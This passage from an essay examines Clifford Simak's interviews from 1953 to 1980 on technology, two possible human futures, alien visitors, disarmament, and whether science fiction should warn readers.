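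But misuse doesn't explain what goes wrong in that house, because nobody in the early City stories uses the aircraft or the atomic power for anything wicked. The machines work as intended, and after a few generations of comfort people dread leaving home so much that Jenkins assumes Jerome Webster will refuse to go. Walker had a point here. According to the same blog, "Full Cycle", the 1955 story about Americans who live in trailers, suggests that suburban life and its reliance on technology keep the human mind from developing. Still, the people in that story haven't given up machines, since they travel the country in vehicles.

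Simak gave the librarians another example of an invention that could leave everyone worse off even if they used it exactly as its makers intended. Science fiction writers had explored physical immortality, he said, and had decided almost unanimously that it would be a curse. It would cause overcrowding and food shortages, and complicate family and property matters. It would also take away old age, which he thought was often the best part of life, and the promise of a hereafter. He was reporting other writers' conclusions, but he plainly agreed with them.

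Simak could have replied that people would be to blame for wanting to live forever, just as the Websters were to blame for staying indoors. But if every bad result counts as misuse, no example could disprove the claim that nothing is wrong with technology, so the claim doesn't tell us much. His answer to Walker is more useful because it judges an invention by whether it makes life more meaningful, a standard the Websters' estate fails however well the robots run it.

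In the Boston dialogue with Asimov, a few months before the Walker interview began, Simak wondered whether a computerized society was making people into "a computerized flock of sheep". In 1971 a computer was usually a large machine in a bank, a university or a government office, and most people knew it only through bills and forms. He may have been afraid that such systems would make everyone alike, or that people would get used to doing as they were told. He didn't elaborate, so we can't tell which he meant. The worry sounds more like the trouble with the Websters than like nuclear terror, because the image of a flock suggests people who are comfortable rather than under attack.

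In a 1980 interview with George Laskowski and Maia for *Lan's Lantern*, Simak said something that seems to contradict his answer to Walker. A discussion of old age and illness had led them to "Shotgun Cure", his 1961 story about an alien remedy that cures every disease but has a drawback. According to Science Fiction Ruminations, Simak said the story treated technology itself as a disease, perhaps the greatest of all. He then corrected himself, saying he meant the machines less than "this rat-race, this high-pressured society", which he thought "can be tied directly to technology".

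The difference is probably one of wording. The "high-pressured society" Simak blamed in 1980 is much the same as the "commercial-industrial society" he blamed in 1972, and he withdrew the stronger statement as soon as he had made it. He was also explaining a story that was nearly twenty years old, so if the harsher remark shows a different view, it may well be the one he held in 1961, before he spoke to Walker. The Walker interview ran from January to June, so the two men probably conducted it by letter, which would have given Simak time to choose his words, whereas in 1980 he was talking at a convention.

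His correction leaves technology's share of the blame unclear, though. In 1972 he described an existing society that used technology poorly. In 1980 he described the society as itself tied to technology, which could mean that machines had helped create the rat race. If so, some of the blame belongs to the machines, or at least to the decision to build so many of them. Simak never resolved this in any of the interviews, and he may not have noticed it.

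### Two futures

When Jim Young visited him at home in May 1973, Simak described two futures for the human race, if it survived. In one, people remain a "great technological race" and go out into space, probably to the stars, despite the limit of the speed of light. In the other, people drop technology after "they have gone so far in that direction", because its triumphs no longer mean anything to them.

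The two futures are less opposed than they look, since people reach the second after achieving the triumphs of the first and growing tired of them. Simak seems to have thought of technology as something a species might outgrow. He wasn't proposing that anyone should destroy the machines, or that people should have stayed on farms like the one he grew up on, with horses and oil lamps.

He said much the same about intelligence. He told Walker that the human intellect was a tool for someday understanding the universe completely, and the "forerunner" of some other factor that would achieve the purpose of life. In 1980 he was still speculating about something "greater than intelligence" that might matter to people in the far future, but he was never able to say what it was.

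He gave the counterculture, young Americans who had turned away from conventional careers and consumer life, as an example of people already heading for the second future. According to Science Fiction Ruminations, he told Young that they talked about "meaningful existence" instead of technology or worldly success. He admitted the movement might not last, but thought members of a later version might be the "forerunners of the future". He also expected that within another hundred years people would try to simplify their lives and possibly use less energy. He said this five months before the Arab oil embargo, which made saving energy a common subject in American newspapers.

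Simak had told Walker in 1972 that technology should be used to make life more "meaningful." A year later he used the same word for the life people looked for after they had lost interest in machines. The two interviews are hard to reconcile. Perhaps he thought that machines could make life more meaningful but that people would never let them. Or he may have had no settled opinion and, as a fiction writer, enjoyed following either idea to see where it went.

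The people in his fiction suffer surprisingly little from losing technology. In *A Choice of Gods*, long life and mental star travel replace medicine and spaceships. Real people would have no such substitutes. A farmer with appendicitis needs a surgeon, and the surgeon depends on a good deal of industry. Simak might have replied that such substitutes could exist, since he believed in extrasensory perception (telepathy and similar powers), which came up next in his conversation with Young. He said that science either lacked the instruments to measure it or was dealing with something that nobody could measure. In 1980 he said that people couldn't rely on "mass technology" and that power lay "within the mind".

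Few scientists, then or since, would have agreed with Simak about telepathy, and without it the second future becomes much harder to achieve. A modest version, in which people use less energy and care more about happiness, doesn't need any special powers, but it would still involve technology.

### Whether better machines make better people

Schweitzer asked Simak how anyone could know that the pilot of a flying saucer wouldn't behave like the Spanish arriving in Mexico. Simak was quite confident that the pilot wouldn't. He said visitors who could cross several light years would come from a very high culture that had probably solved its own problems. They wouldn't want living room, because they would have learned to control their population, or raw materials, because they could make new ones. They wouldn't want slaves either, since their machines could do far more work than any human body.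 He thought they would come out of curiosity.

Schweitzer then asked whether moral advancement goes along with technological advancement. "In the case of the human race it does not," Simak said.

Simak contradicts himself to some extent here, within a minute. But most of what he says about the aliens concerns what they need, and on this argument they leave us alone because we have nothing they want. Later in the interview he even allows that their morality could be "much worse" than ours, which makes sense only if he was relying on their wealth, rather than their goodness, to keep them peaceful.

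Simak's remark that the aliens would probably have solved their own problems is the weak part of his argument. If he meant their wars and hatreds, he was crediting technically advanced aliens with the same progress he denied to technically advanced humans. A defender could say that a species with such powerful weapons must either learn to live in peace or destroy itself, so only peaceful species ever reach us. That argument is reasonable, but Simak doesn't make it in the interview, and his view may simply reflect a fondness for aliens.

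The argument from wealth isn't very reliable either. The Spanish in Mexico wanted gold and land, but they also wanted converts and glory, which a machine that manufactures raw materials doesn't supply. Simak's own fiction shows the problem too, since the man who kills the robin in "Aesop" apparently doesn't do it out of hunger.

Simak softened his denial about humans almost at once. He thought people had become "perhaps a little better behaved", since they burned fewer witches and massacred fewer populations except in times of "great war madness". That exception is very large, and Simak himself traced *City* to the concentration camps. He also said that no two religions were now fighting each other, although Christian and Muslim militias had been fighting in Lebanon since 1975. His example of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bombs, was stronger. Simak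 said that the country had disgraced Oppenheimer and then honoured him thirty years later. It actually took nine years, from the loss of his security clearance in 1954 to a presidential award in 1963, which helps Simak's case.

Simak explained the slow progress by saying that people were still too new to the technological age and too fond of their "toys of destruction". The exact wording is uncertain, which matters a little because "too entranced" gives a reason why people haven't improved further, while "tremendously entranced", the version in Science Fiction Ruminations, only describes them. Either way, he called the weapons toys, which again puts the fault with the people using them.

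Simak hoped that people would eventually give up their weapons. "What's to stop us from total disarmament, given two hundred years?" he asked. Schweitzer had already told him that everyone has to disarm at once, because a single country that keeps its weapons can dominate all the others. Simak didn't really answer this. He said that sociological and psychological studies might help people realize, in a couple of centuries, that nations could live together. He added that the Russian people wanted peace as badly as Americans did, and that in another hundred years the public might be able to put enough pressure on governments.

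Simak also put some faith in changes of leadership, though his example was strange. When Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, Simak and many of his newspaper colleagues were sorry, because each side had known how far it could push the other. Then they found they got along better with the new leaders for quite a while. He took this to mean that there is always a chance of a more reasonable man. It could equally mean that experienced newspapermen were bad at predicting which leader would be more reasonable.

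None of these hopes depends on better machines. The nearest thing to a technical solution is psychology and sociology, through which Simak expected people to learn something about themselves. That fits what he had told Walker, because if the fault lies in people, people have to change. Self-knowledge doesn't help with Schweitzer's problem, however, because two countries can both understand that they would be safer without weapons and still be afraid to disarm first.

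### Whether fiction should warn

In 1953 Simak thought that science fiction might help people to change. He ended his talk to the librarians by saying that it mainly offered enjoyment, but that he sensed a "subsidiary purpose" too. According to the text on Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations, he said it would have done more than entertain if it helped "even slightly" to make people realize "our problems and their dangers", or pointed to the right course "even by indirection". He also expected writers to keep noticing new dangers before the general public did.

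He had a reason to say this to librarians, who had to decide whether the books deserved shelf space. He had just conceded in the talk that science fiction wasn't yet literature, so it needed some other merit. But he probably meant the claim, because he worded it so modestly, with "slightly" and "indirection".

Twenty years later he was less hopeful. When Young asked whether science fiction should warn people about future problems, Simak answered that stories about life after a nuclear war had been its most successful warnings. Apart from the atomic threat, he didn't think writers had been very effective at "placing ourselves in the position of pamphleteers". Yet this was the one subject he had called exhausted in 1953. Two years after that, Walter M. Miller began publishing *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, which Simak greatly admired, in a magazine.

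In 1975 Simak complained to Truesdale and McGuire about topical stories, such as those about overpopulation in which each person has one square foot to stand on. He called these "gimmick stories". He said topical writing started trends, and trends set the whole field back. A few stories about life after a catastrophe were fine, but then everybody thought he had to write one. When the interviewers told him that Jim Baen, the editor of *Galaxy*, now wanted more cheerful stories, Simak said Baen could carry this too far, because nobody can be happy all the time. But he agreed that writers shouldn't "beat these old drums of running scared".

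His opinion seems to have changed more here than it did about technology. In 1953 he praised writers for reacting to the problems of the day, and in 1975 he hoped that they wouldn't start doing it. Boredom probably explains part of the change. He had watched one fashion after another fade for more than forty years, and warnings become less alarming when they are printed repeatedly.

He had written at least one topical novel himself. In *Why Call Them Back from Heaven?* (1967), an enormous company freezes the dead until science can revive them, and the living go without comforts to save money for their second lives. Robert Ettinger had proposed freezing the dead in a popular book three years earlier, so Simak was following a current idea into the future, as the overpopulation writers did. The freezing in the novel may work, but people are miserable anyway because they are so busy saving for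 it that they hardly live.
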